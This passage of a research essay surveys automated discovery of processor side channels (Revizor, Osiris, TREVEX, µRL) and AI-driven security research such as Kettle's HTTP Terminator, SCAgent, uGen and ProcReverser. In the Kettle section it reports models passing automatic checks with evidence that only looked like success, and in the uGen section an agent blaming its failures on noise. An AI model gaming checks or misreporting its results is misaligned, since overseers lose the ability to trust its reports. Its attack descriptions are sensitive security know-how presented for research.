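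A full description isn't always enough, though. Mathematicians had a complete and mathematically correct account of RSA for almost twenty years, but it assumed that the device producing a signature never makes mistakes, and every real device occasionally does. Boneh and colleagues concluded that a purely mathematical analysis of a cryptographic method is insufficient, because the way people build it matters too. They found their attack by correcting the model to allow for errors, which required no experiment because everyone already knew that computers sometimes make them.

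## What have automated search tools found?

CheckMate searched a processor description that people had written for it. Since about 2020, researchers have also built tools that search real processors by running huge numbers of generated programs and watching for leaks. These tools have found leaks that nobody had predicted, including one that AMD calls a new class, so they are probably the best evidence that a lack of experiments was holding back discovery.

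The hard part is building a test oracle that can distinguish a leak from the processor's ordinary activity, preferably without a description of the leak in advance.

### How Revizor recognises a leak

Revizor is an open-source tool from researchers at Microsoft and several universities. It uses a method called model-based relational testing, which Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2023), in *Revizor*, describe in five steps:

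1. The tool generates a short random program.
2. It generates a series of random inputs, which set the starting contents of memory and registers.
3. It runs the program on the processor with each input and records which parts of the cache changed.
4. It runs the program with the same inputs on a software model, which lists everything the processor is expected to reveal.
5. It looks for two inputs that should be indistinguishable according to the model but left different traces on the processor.

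In the simplest model, the processor never works ahead, and an attacker can learn only which addresses the program reads, writes and jumps to. The rule is that, for any program p and inputs i and j, if Model(p, i) = Model(p, j), then Trace(p, i, μ) = Trace(p, j, μ), where μ is the processor's internal state at the start. Any exception means that the processor has revealed something the model doesn't account for.

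*Hide and Seek with Spectres* (Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a three-instruction program that reads memory address B only if a number, A, equals 10. In the first two runs A is 10, so the processor starts to predict the read. In the third run A is 40 and B is 10, and in the fourth A is 20 and B is 70. The program should skip the read both times, so under the model these two runs should have identical traces. But the processor predicts the read and fetches address B before it has finished comparing A with 10. Addresses 10 and 70 fall in different 64-byte blocks of the cache, so the traces differ and Revizor reports a leak. Fetching data on a wrong prediction is the core of Spectre, and Revizor can find it using a model that doesn't include prediction.

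Revizor compares runs on the chip only with each other, and uses the model to choose which ones to compare. The model can therefore be far simpler than the processor, and nobody needs to know the processor's design. Once people understand a leak, they can add it to the model. For example, if they add the rule that any conditional jump may briefly go the wrong way, Revizor stops reporting ordinary Spectre leaks and looks for others.

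The first campaign with Microsoft's *Revizor*, on two Intel processors, found examples of all three types of speculative leak known at the time, along with new variants of Spectre. One of these variants, which reveals how long a division takes, took more than 20 hours of testing to find. According to the list of finds on *Revizor*'s website, the campaign also showed that a write on recent Intel processors can affect the cache before the processor makes it final, which the designers of several proposed defences had assumed couldn't happen.

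### Two months of tests in 16 hours

Most random tests cannot find a speculative leak. A test can find one only if the processor speculates incorrectly, the discarded work changes the cache, and the model gives the same result for at least two inputs. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* estimates that fewer than 0.5% of random combinations of program and input meet all three conditions. The original Revizor nonetheless ran every test through the model, which was the slowest step.

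The new version of the tool handles each condition with little computation. It first reads the processor's built-in counters, which are meant for engineers who want to make programs faster, and drops the test if they show that the processor discarded no work. It then runs the program again with a barrier after every instruction, which stops the processor from working ahead, and drops the test if the cache ends up the same. For the remaining tests, it works out which parts of an input affect the model's prediction and changes only the other parts, so that every input has a partner to compare it with.

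A campaign of 130 million test cases then took 16 hours; the researchers estimated that the earlier version would have needed more than two months. They achieved this by thinking about what a useful test has to do, not by using faster machines.

The campaign found two new leaks. The first, "string comparison overrun", affected all four of the Intel and AMD processors tested. Some instructions compare two pieces of text up to a given length. If the length hasn't arrived from memory yet, the processor keeps comparing past the end, and the cache then shows whether it soon found a match. An attacker who controls one of the texts can use this to guess what is stored after the other. The researchers' prototype reached 22 bytes past the end when the processor compared two bytes at a time. The attacker doesn't need to train a predictor first, and a single instruction starts the discarded work and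 leaves the trace.

The second leak, "zero dividend injection", affected only the Intel processors. A program can divide a number that is too big for one register by supplying it in two halves. If the upper half is late, the processor uses zero instead and continues. For example, 2<sup>64</sup> divided by 4 equals 2<sup>63</sup> divided by 2, but the processor briefly gets 0 for the first division and the correct answer for the second. Instructions that use the result can leave a trace that distinguishes the two. The researchers believed this was the first documented case of a commercial processor guessing a value. *Opening Pandora's Box* had warned about value prediction two years earlier, but nothing suggests that its readers would have looked for it in division.

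Neither leak appeared in 500,000 random programs when the inputs were also random. With the new way of choosing inputs, the same number of programs revealed the division leak 11 times and the string leak three times. The speed and quality of testing clearly mattered. Someone who already knew about Spectre could have asked whether string instructions also run past their limits and found out with a short program, but apparently nobody had asked.

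Soon after the researchers started testing string instructions, an unusually large number of tests passed the filters, and about three hours later Revizor reported the violation that turned out to be the string leak. They knew immediately that it was new, because nobody had reported a speculative leak from those instructions, but they didn't know what caused it. Revizor shortened the random program to 14 instructions. The researchers then removed one instruction at a time until they found the one responsible, and worked out by hand what the processor was doing.

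### Transient Scheduler Attacks

These campaigns ran all their code inside the kernel, so they could show that a processor leaked data but not that one program could spy on another. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended Revizor to test the boundaries between ordinary programs, between a program and the kernel, and between virtual machines, which let several customers share one cloud computer. A template controls how the processor crosses the boundary, and the tool fills the gaps in the template with random instructions. It then checks whether the attacker's measurements depend on the victim's data in a way the model doesn't allow.

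Switching sides makes the measurements noisier, because the processor runs internal code that outsiders can't inspect. The tool first measures each case 15 times. If it detects a difference, it repeats the test with larger samples, up to 320 measurements, and reports a leak only if the difference remains statistically convincing.

The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD processors. They ran almost 30 million programs and took more than 20 billion measurements in 88 machine-days, or about two weeks on six machines. The tool detected every known type of leak that the tests could have revealed, with only two false positives. It also found four new leaks in AMD processors.

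Two of the four let a program read system settings it shouldn't have access to. The settings aren't sensitive, and AMD doesn't plan to fix the leaks, but the company had said in a white paper that its processors weren't vulnerable to this kind of attack. Someone relying on that paper would have ruled out both leaks.

The other two were more serious. One let a virtual machine infer the contents of another's recently used memory, one bit at a time. The other let an ordinary program recover data from roughly the last 32 writes, including those by the kernel. When the paper came out, the researchers still didn't know why the first leak happened. They had a program that triggered it, and thought simpler ones might exist.

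AMD could explain both because it had the design. According to AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), the processor sometimes predicts that a read will finish quickly and starts later instructions before it detects that the read has failed. AMD calls this a "false completion". Those instructions can receive data left over from another program. The processor then repeats the read and the instructions that depended on it, without the full clean-up that usually follows a wrong prediction.

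AMD also says that standard methods can't recover the leftover data, because reads and writes that receive it don't fetch anything or change the cache. The data can only affect how long other instructions take. Revizor checked only the cache, but it found the leak because some of its random programs contained a race, in which a small delay determined whether a later read ran before an error stopped it. That read did change the cache. A person who knew how false completions work might have concluded that a cache test would find nothing.

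The practical danger is moderate. An attacker must already be running code on the machine and usually has to make the victim repeat the same work many times. AMD doesn't think a website could carry out the attacks. The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) gives the leak between virtual machines a severity score of 5.6 out of 10, and the two leaks of system settings 3.8 each.

### Other ways to search

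Other tools start from known attacks. Transynther, from 2020, randomly combines pieces of Meltdown-type attacks. One thread fills the processor's internal buffers with recognisable values while another runs the generated code and looks for those values. Transynther found Medusa, a leak from a buffer that Intel processors use to combine writes. Nobody had to design the attack, but the tool could only look for leaks similar to the ones it started with.

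*Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that searches for new side channels by trying instructions in groups of three. The first instruction puts part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and the third shows by its timing whether it changed. The tool found four new timing channels on Intel and AMD processors. One reveals where the kernel is in memory, even on what were then Intel's latest designs. Another can carry messages between virtual machines on different processor cores at up to 1,000 bits per second without using the memory system, and the researchers demonstrated it on Amazon's cloud. The tool doesn't need a theory of which part of the processor is responsible, though its designers had to know that timing can reveal internal state.

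In 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors by running random programs both normally and with barriers that limited how far the processor could work ahead. The two versions should always produce the same result, but sometimes they didn't. After a wrong prediction, the processor could restore a register incorrectly and leave another program's data in it. Ormandy explains in *Zenbleed* that standard routines for handling text use these registers, so the leftover data could include the computer's main password. A program could read this data directly, without having to time the cache as in a Spectre attack.

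Researchers can search more thoroughly when the processor's design is public. *DejaVuzz* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open designs, BOOM and XiangShan, in software simulation. The simulation let the tool follow secret data through the processor's internal parts and prepare the predictors for each test without disturbing the test itself. It found five new vulnerabilities and covered 4.7 times as much of the relevant behaviour as an earlier fuzzer. Xu and colleagues argue that tools for closed processors depend too heavily on templates and fixed side channels to find much that is new.

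Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) similarly argue in *µRL* that fuzzing, as researchers currently use it on processors, works only in small domains, and that Transynther found Medusa because Medusa was only "mild randomization" away from known attacks. They wanted a system that could find the next Spectre or Meltdown, so they tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their system is a small neural network, not one of the language-model agents that now look for software flaws. It builds sequences of up to ten instructions, adding one at a time, and on one Intel processor it chose from 12,598 instructions. The reward is higher for sequences that cause more discarded work or leave more recognisable bytes in the cache, and lower for longer sequences.

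After training runs of up to ten and a half days, Tol and colleagues reported eight new classes of mechanism that start transient execution. For example, arithmetic errors that the processor was set to ignore could still make it briefly run the wrong instructions. Some sequences leaked even though they contained an instruction that Intel documents as forcing earlier work to finish before later work begins. The automatic test looked for bytes that the researchers had planted, so a positive result shows that transient execution happened, but not that an attacker could steal another program's data. The system may search farther from known programs than a fuzzer does, but its reward still depends on known signs of trouble. The researchers chose the internal counters from earlier studies and used Flush+Reload to read the cache.

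The newest of these tools, *TREVEX* (2026), tested many more processors, covering 20 microarchitectures from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. Developed at the German research centre behind Osiris, it looks for any unexpected transient flow of data between programs, without needing the processor's design or a model of what may leak. It found that the circuit for dividing fractional numbers on some AMD processors can reveal data from earlier calculations, even to a malicious website. Revizor had already found a similar leak from division by zero. AMD rates the new leak as low severity and lists only its first-generation Zen processors and their Zen+ successors as affected.

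### Are these new classes or variants?

Researchers and manufacturers sometimes disagree about whether an attack is new. *TREVEX* also describes a way to inject false values into another program's calculations. The researchers first reported it as a new issue because earlier examples needed unusually small numbers as inputs and theirs didn't. AMD (2026) classified it under a 2021 vulnerability, saying that the existing description had never required such inputs. SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026) notes that the practical question is whether the defences people installed in 2021 also stop the new version.

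In this case, the manufacturer chose the broader category, but AMD itself called Transient Scheduler Attacks "a new class of speculative side channels". The Revizor researchers also called the string and division leaks new classes in 2023.

These discoveries look less new when classified by mechanism. If ZombieLoad is a variant because it relies on discarded work leaving a trace, then the string leak, the division leaks and Medusa are variants too. Transient Scheduler Attacks have a better claim to being a new class, because the processor doesn't do its usual clean-up and the data escapes through the timing of other instructions. But they still depend on the processor using data too early and then discarding the result. The Osiris channels apply a long-used kind of measurement in new places.

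Zenbleed is harder to classify. It began with a wrong prediction, but the secret ended up in the program's official results, so it doesn't fit the description of a side channel. It could count as a new class of attack, or as an ordinary design error that happened to involve prediction and affected one generation of chips.

So far, automated search has found many variants and perhaps one or two borderline classes, but nothing comparable to Rowhammer or Spectre. The fuzzer Blacksmith has a similar record in memory research. Over the same years, researchers who chose their own experiments found RowPress, column disturbance and the leak from Apple's prefetcher, all of which are more plausibly new classes. *TREVEX* acknowledges that people have found most transient-execution attacks by hand. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the tools, because far more people have worked by hand and the tools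 were built specifically to look for transient leaks.

### Could such a tool have found Spectre?

Revizor's developers argue that it can detect undiscovered types of leak because it "does not assume any specific leakage mechanism". There is good evidence for this. Nobody had programmed Revizor to look for a leak in string comparison, and its cache test found the AMD leaks even though standard methods couldn't recover the data.

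The simplest version of the method also relies on old ideas. The rule that a secret shouldn't affect what an attacker observes comes from a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, and researchers knew how to read the cache by around 2005. In the 2023 experiments, even random programs with random inputs revealed Spectre 272 times in 100,000 programs. The model they were tested against didn't include prediction. The same tool, built in 2006, would probably have found Spectre without anyone having thought of the attack.

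A tool that checked the cache for differences the official instructions couldn't explain could have led to Spectre's discovery more than ten years earlier. The missing part was the decision to make that check. In 2006, hardly anyone would have seen a reason to, since most people assumed that programs couldn't see work the processor had discarded. After Spectre showed that the check was worthwhile, researchers built the tools within a few years.

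Meltdown would have been harder to find this way. The 2023 campaign missed it, although researchers had known about it for five years, because the tests avoided the memory errors that trigger it. The 2025 version found Meltdown because the developers had added a step that directs some of a program's reads to kernel memory. Earlier discoveries guided the search, since the developers built each group of tests around at least one known leak, but they didn't fully determine the results. On one AMD processor, the tests designed for Meltdown revealed the leak of recent writes, which has a different cause.

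The same choices also make some leaks hard for Revizor to find. Its filters discard any test in which the processor doesn't throw work away, so they would tend to miss silent stores and other leaks that involve no wrong prediction. The first campaign ran with prefetching switched off to reduce noise, which would have hidden a prefetcher like Apple's. In 2023 the tool missed two known leaks even though it had tested all the instructions they require. These leaks appear only after the processor has run a variety of programs, and Revizor was running the same one repeatedly. The developers could have made the programs more likely to leak in familiar ways, but decided against it because the changes might rule out conditions that an unknown leak needs.

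Someone with the processor's design can use a more general test. *Phantom Trails* (2025) describes a fuzzer that looks for secret data wherever it appears inside a simulated processor, whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. Without templates based on earlier attacks or example programs to start from, it found every known speculative vulnerability in the open BOOM design within 24 hours, as well as a new variant of Spectre. BOOM is much simpler than a commercial processor, and simulating a large design is slow. But Intel and AMD had their own designs and could have tried a search like this long before 2018 if they had considered leftover data inside the processor a security problem.

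## What new attack techniques have AI systems found, and what held them back?

Revizor generates its tests largely at random, and µRL learns by trial and error. Language models can also read manuals, which neither of those systems can do, so they might supply ideas as well as tests. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) reports the most direct trial of this so far. James Kettle directs research at PortSwigger, a company that makes tools for testing websites. His system, the HTTP Terminator, generated tens of thousands of ideas for attacks, tried them on real websites and found about 700 vulnerable targets. It also produced the idea behind what Kettle considers a new class of attack, though he was the one who saw its importance.

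### When two servers disagree

A visitor's request to a large website usually reaches a front-end server first, which passes it to a back-end server. The front-end often sends many visitors' requests over one shared connection. Under HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's communication rules, little separates one request from the next. If the two servers disagree about where a request ends, the back-end can treat the end of one visitor's request as the start of another's. Researchers call this a desync. An attacker who causes one can alter other people's requests or receive replies meant for them, sometimes including their login credentials.

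Kettle chose desync attacks because he could judge the results. He had revived interest in them in 2019 and spent four years studying them, so he was unlikely to mistake an old idea for a new one. He counted a result as novel if it was a new way to cause a desync, a new pattern or class of desync, or a new way to exploit one. He also wanted proof on a live website run by someone else, because desyncs depend on how two servers behave together. A model that reads one server's code can easily produce original ideas that don't work in any realistic combination of servers.

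### Could a model reinvent an unpublished technique?

Kettle first looked for a task that was hard for the best models. He asked them to come up with a technique he had invented and tested but never published. Using an unpublished technique matters because a model that reproduces a published one may have read about it.

The technique uses the back-end's limit on header length to reveal whether a front-end rewrites what passes through it. Almost all servers reject a header, one of the labelled lines at the top of a request, if it is too long. If the front-end expands some of the characters, the back-end will reject a header that would otherwise have fitted. In Kettle's example, the longest filler that the server accepted dropped from 64,040 characters to 64,030 when he replaced two ordinary characters with two unusual bytes, so the front-end must have added ten bytes.

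When Kettle asked how to detect a front-end that changes its input, the models never suggested this technique. When he asked specifically about unusual characters in headers and ruled out one easy answer, the success rate rose to 5%. He had found the technique by adapting an older one, which compared response times for names just within and just over a length limit. When he gave the models the older technique as a hint, the success rate fell back to zero. Their answers focused on timing and left out the more general idea of using a limit to measure something. Shortly before publishing, he repeated the test with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the success rate with the hint was 30%.

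Kettle doesn't report how many attempts he made, so the exact percentages may not mean much. Still, going from zero to 30% with the same hint is a substantial improvement between generations of models. But he already knew the answer when he chose the hint. A researcher without the answer can't tell which of many old techniques is worth adapting, and would also have to test the wrong suggestions to find the right one.

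PentesterLab (2026) describes another test, in which Eddie Zhang tried several AI-assisted methods of finding a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, before anyone had released a description or a fix. An autonomous tool called Strix ran for almost 12 hours and missed it. The task was arguably easier than Kettle's, since the flaw was of a familiar kind.

### Thirty thousand candidates

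The failed hint influenced the design of the HTTP Terminator. The failure suggested that giving a model more context can make it less creative by tying it to known techniques, which PentesterLab found particularly interesting. When Kettle first asked in general terms for new ways to confuse web servers, he got almost nothing new. Many suggestions looked copied from his own papers, and the best were old ideas obscure enough that a newcomer might think they were new.

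Kettle therefore gave the model very little to read at a time. The system split 138 standards documents, which specify how web and email software should behave, into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model proposed one to five test requests for each fragment. After the system removed duplicates, 30,000 requests remained.

The system then tried the candidates on 30,000 websites whose owners allow security testing. The test oracle uses an ordinary request that normally gets the same reply every time, and checks whether the reply changes when the system sends a candidate over a separate connection. If it does, the candidate has probably affected someone else's traffic. As with Revizor, this comparison can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

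All of this ran on one rented server. The main restriction was Kettle's limit of less than one request per second to each site. The system also modifies and combines its candidates, and given enough time would try more than a billion variations on every site. At one request per second, a billion requests to a single site would take over 30 years. The trials took little computing power, but the system still needed good candidates to start with.

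### What the trials found

The most successful candidate came from a sentence in an old web standard about a special format for replies. Kettle says he would never have paid it much attention, because it didn't concern requests and he had never seen that kind of header cause a desync. The model proposed a request that imitated the whole format, but this failed on every target. A simpler version worked on more than 200 websites, including an American bank's, and on several makes of server. Only the trials could show that the model had found the right sentence but was apparently wrong about how the attack should work.

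The models were worse at turning a desync into a proven attack. Kettle calls their understanding of the subject "terrible". They kept mistaking normal behaviour for a vulnerability, as inexperienced human testers do, and he couldn't correct this by changing their instructions. Some also got past his automatic checks with evidence that only looked like success. He gradually moved the job of judging success from the model to ordinary code, and eventually the system produced no false positives.

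This stage did lead to one new technique. Stealing other users' replies is unreliable on many sites because two replies from the back-end can arrive too close together, which makes the front-end drop the connection. Kettle had the model generate 16 possible improvements, and the system tested each one on every target. The only one that worked delayed the second reply until the victim's request arrived, which removed the problem on many sites. Kettle was surprised that the other 15 failed.

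Faulty testing also hid some of the model's good ideas. Kettle noticed that a Meta server behaved strangely when a request stated its length in an unusual way. He told two collaborators, who used the same trick to break into another company's login server. When he looked into why his own system hadn't found that server, he discovered that a bug in his test software had been spoiling every request of this type. Once he fixed it, the system reported many successes with candidates that the model had invented months earlier. One of them worked on most of a bank's public systems.

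### How shared-parser confusion arose

The discovery Kettle values most came from the trials with the reply format. He had added a step that gave the model the evidence from each success and the fragment that inspired it. The model had to suggest one to three explanations and consider whether any had security implications beyond that desync. Kettle then sent a follow-up telling the model it wasn't thinking big enough, which helped slightly.

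The model found that the rule in the standard was meant for responses, and that a server might wrongly apply it to requests if it used the same code to read both. In only some runs, it also reached the much more general idea that a request could exploit any feature for processing responses.

A front-end server reads requests from visitors and responses from the back-end. The two formats are similar, so programmers have good reason to use the same parser, the code that splits a message into its parts, for both. Someone testing how a server handles requests would concentrate on features that belong in requests. But if the parser is shared, an attacker can also use a request to reach features intended only for responses.

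Kettle saw at once how much this could matter. It explained odd behaviour he had noticed before, such as servers processing a cookie-setting header in a request, even though that header belongs in responses. The one close match he found in earlier work was by the researcher Orange Tsai, who had used a related trick on the Apache web server in 2024 but hadn't generalised it to other servers. Kettle named the idea shared-parser confusion. He writes that "neither of us would have discovered it alone," referring to himself and the system.

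In principle, someone could have had this idea without running any trials, because the standards and the source code of several popular servers are public, and programmers often reuse code. But the model had already worked from the same sentence when it wrote the candidate, and Kettle reports the general idea only from the later step, when the model had a result to explain. Earlier timing measurements similarly prompted the question behind Meltdown.

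In a summary of the study, *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), Kettle calls shared-parser confusion a new class of vulnerability. That is reasonable if we classify attacks by mechanism, because the cause is the shared code and a desync is only one possible result. But the attacks he has demonstrated with it are desyncs, a class that was already known, and Tsai's work partly overlaps with his. Kettle is also judging his own system. The claim will look stronger if other researchers use the idea to produce attacks other than desyncs.

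### Where a person still made a difference

Kettle attributes much of the system's success to what he calls the cascade, in which one discovery suggests the next. One cascade began when a bug in his software garbled a candidate request. The garbled request made an investment website leak part of its memory. The system detected the leak only because it changed the reply's status code. Kettle realised that the system was probably causing other dangerous behaviour and missing it, so he added a check for replies that mixed text with binary data.

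The new check found a server that answered one request twice. Kettle considers this effectively a new class of desync, because it doesn't require the servers to disagree about a request's length, but he couldn't turn it into a working attack. He then extended the check to look for more cases and found a different flaw, in the widely used Apache Traffic Server, whose developers have since fixed it. At every step he had to interpret a result and change what the system looked for.

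When Kettle tried to automate this process, the model made useful small connections but, even with heavy prompting, struggled with larger ones that he could see himself. The new candidates it suggested led to only a few minor findings, possibly because the original 30,000 had already covered most of the possibilities. Besides shared-parser confusion, the model proposed two new kinds of attack that Kettle thinks are worth pursuing, though he hasn't shown that either causes real harm.

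The program's design also held the system back. Kettle had written the checks for unusual behaviour into the program, so the model couldn't add new ones. He thinks storing the checks as data might have let some of these cascades happen without him. It is therefore hard to tell from this study how much the system was limited by a lack of judgement and how much by being unable to add checks.

Kettle calls the method of evaluation the most important part of such a system. Too many false alarms bury the real discoveries, and an evaluation that is too specific finds only what the designer expected. He advises researchers who want to work by hand without competition from AI to choose topics where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult. He also concludes that a person adds the most in the cascade. In the podcast interview *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs*, Wilson (2026)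 likewise presents the research as novel but warns listeners not to expect such results from a single prompt.

### Does AI find only new instances of old mistakes?

Many security experts doubted that AI could do original research, and their experience gave them good reason. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, but that he had never seen them report a new kind of vulnerability. A scan with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the HAWK attack, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, which was of low severity.

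Stenberg's post prompted other researchers to examine curl, and a later release came with 18 published vulnerabilities, a record for the project. AISLE (2026), a security company that sells AI analysis, found six of them. One scan evidently did not show how many flaws remained, but the larger number doesn't contradict Stenberg's point about the kind of flaws found.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April, reports that the same model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla thinks an elite human researcher could have found every one, and doubts that future models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability. It argues that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about whether it works correctly. This argument is less convincing for desyncs, because nobody designed all the possible combinations of front-end and back-end servers, and for processors,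 as Spectre showed.

Ptacek and Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, suggest that models are good at finding vulnerabilities because they have learned all the documented kinds of bug and match code against them. An attack either works or fails, so an agent can also keep trying without a person to judge each attempt. This would make AI very good at finding known classes of bug, but knowledge of old bugs is less help in finding a mechanism that hasn't been documented.

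The statistics mostly fit this account. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that people found with the help of AI. According to Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, memory corruption, which includes buffer overflows, accounts for 50.1% of the weaknesses that AI finds, compared with 18.4% across all vulnerabilities published in 2026. Memory corruption may make up a larger share of AI's finds partly because it often makes a program crash, which a computer can easily detect. But such counts would probably miss a new class of attack, because they sort flaws into existing categories. For example, when Spectre appeared, MITRE's catalogue had no entry that fully fitted it.

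In October, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that an OpenAI model had found a flaw, which Axios described as one of AI's most consequential security discoveries to date. A flaw can be that serious and still work in a familiar way, so severity doesn't settle whether an attack technique is new either.

Stenberg and Mozilla wrote before Kettle published, and they described a different task, in which tools searched the source code of one program for mistakes. Kettle asked specifically for new techniques, gave the model unusual starting points and tested the results on thousands of combinations of servers. The sceptics are right about most of what AI has found, but this is partly because of what people have asked it to do.

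### AI agents that study hardware

Researchers who use AI agents on hardware and operating systems have mainly automated work that people already know how to do. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a search for new attacks. It presents SCAgent, which looks for side channels on iPhones. An ordinary app can ask the operating system for system-wide figures, such as total memory use, and changes in these figures can reveal what the user is doing in another app.

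In SCAgent, a language model reads the system's documentation and proposes things to measure. A verifier checks that each proposal agrees with the documentation and that an ordinary app could make the measurement. In a short trial, the measurement must then distinguish between user activities at least twice as accurately as guessing. When the verifier rejects a proposal, it gives the reason so the model can avoid similar mistakes. The researchers included these checks because language models often suggest functions that don't exist or that apps aren't allowed to use.

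SCAgent found 39 previously unreported channels for measuring activity, spread across 24 system interfaces. Even when the researchers excluded every channel known from earlier studies, the system could identify which of 100 apps a user had opened with 95.0% accuracy, and which of 100 websites with 90.1%. Blocking the known channels would not be enough to protect users. The researchers reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026. The new channels are of a known kind, and the researchers had given SCAgent the earlier channels as starting examples.

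uGen has a different purpose. Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) designed it to rebuild published attacks for a particular processor, so that defenders can check whether the processor is vulnerable. To see which parts of *uGen* mattered, they had an open model, Qwen3-Coder, attempt the simplest form of Spectre on an ARM processor. They ran each version of the system ten times and counted a run as successful if it recovered at least half of the secret data.

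| Agents | Added notes on the attack | Specialised hardware measurements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | Yes | 0% |
| One | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Two | Yes | No | 10% |
| Two | Yes | Yes | 70% |

Spectre had been public for years, yet the model needed both extra knowledge and measurements to reproduce it reliably. For instance, the boundary between a fast and a slow memory read was nearly ten times lower on the ARM processor than on the x86 processors that most examples assume, and the model couldn't reliably correct for this without measuring it. A single agent often attributed its failed attacks to the processor's defences or random noise instead of its own mistakes. In Fogh's failed test of Meltdown, too, a problem with the experiment looked like a property of the chip. With only ten runs per version, the difference between 50% and 70% could easily be chance. Dipta and colleagues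 used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may need less help.

*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates the measurements themselves. The researchers gave the system 26 questions about how a processor makes predictions, runs instructions ahead of time and uses its caches, such as how many return addresses it can store. Agents with separate roles design an experiment, review the plan, write the program, diagnose failures and interpret the results. This resembles the patient work Horn and his colleagues did to reconstruct Intel's jump predictor.

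The researchers had reliable answers to 16 of the questions for the C910, a commercial processor, and to 20 for a processor simulated in the program gem5. The system attempted each question five times. It was right in 81.3% of attempts on the C910 and 83.0% on gem5, and it answered all but one question correctly at least once. The exception was how far the C910 works ahead before it discards the results, which is important for judging whether an attack is practical. The C910's design is public, so the language model might have seen some of the answers in training. This is less of a concern for gem5, because the researchers varied the simulated processor's settings and hid them from the agents.

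Lyu and colleagues also gave the whole job to a single agent without special checks on its evidence. It was right only 17.5% of the time on the C910. Across both processors, it ran an average of 75 test programs per attempt, while the full system ran about 23. The full system processed almost four times as much text, so it used more reasoning and fewer experiments to get much better results.

All 26 questions are based on conditions already known to matter for Spectre attacks. ProcReverser can check whether a processor meets them, but it doesn't look for conditions that nobody has listed. It could reduce the work of finding a new class of attack by answering routine questions about an undocumented chip, as long as its answers are reliable.

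The system made one of its mistakes when the researchers asked whether the simulated processor was fetching data in advance, a feature they had switched off. The agents planned two measurements, but their program made only the first. It found that reading memory in order took about 7 clock cycles per block, compared with 16 in random order. With the evidence check disabled, the system repeated this measurement three times with different settings, got the same gap, and wrongly concluded that the processor was fetching ahead. With the check enabled, the system noticed that the second measurement was missing. It then tested directly whether blocks the program had never read were already in the cache, found almost none, and correctly reported no sign of fetching ahead. More thought about the first timings could have raised doubts about the wrong answer, but the second measurement was needed to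 settle the question.

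## How much could a superhuman reasoner work out without new experiments?

ProcReverser got better results from fewer test programs by reasoning more. A much better reasoner might need even fewer tests, and none for some attacks. For other attacks it would always need some, because the documents are consistent with several different chips and the reasoner has to find out which one it is dealing with.

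### Three frames of a falling apple

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the optimistic case in a short story, *That Alien Message*. The average person in the story has an IQ of 140. One day the stars start to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Over a month and a half, people record the changes as about 4.2 million ones and zeros. They study which parts of the message resemble each other and work out that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space.

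Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. But after years of work on one picture, the brilliant scientists in his story still have two main theories of the message. They need the start of a second picture, ten years later, to choose between them, and after the third picture they have to make a major revision to the theory they chose.

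The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that far too many theories would fit a few frames. The frames might show that the apple accelerates downwards, but it would also do that if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation needs an enormous mass somewhere out of view, so a reasoner who prefers simple theories would rank it low.

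Watching more apples wouldn't help much, because a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the gravity of another apple half a metre away pulls it. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects on Earth, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. In the essay, titotal also asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics projects that included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

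Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky's is about which hypotheses a reasoner would think of, while titotal's is about which ones it would have good reason to believe, and titotal seems right about that. But a hypothesis about a computer attack can be useful even if it is probably false, because a short program is often enough to test it. Fogh thought Meltdown was unlikely, but his writing about the idea still helped Prescher find it.

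A reasoner looking for attacks would also have far more than three frames to work with. It could read processor manuals, patents, source code and decades of research papers, so how much it could find without new experiments depends largely on how many undiscovered attacks are already implicit in them.

### Published facts that nobody has combined

In the 1980s Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible medical treatment just by reading published papers. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers paid little attention to each other's work, and nobody had proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil until Swanson did. Doctors at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial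 with 32 patients and concluded that the supplements may help them tolerate cold.

Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who work on this kind of discovery, credit Swanson with the term "undiscovered public knowledge". The term fits several attacks whose underlying facts were already in print, including the simplest form of Spectre and the format-string attack. After 2014, the same was true of using Rowhammer to take over a computer.

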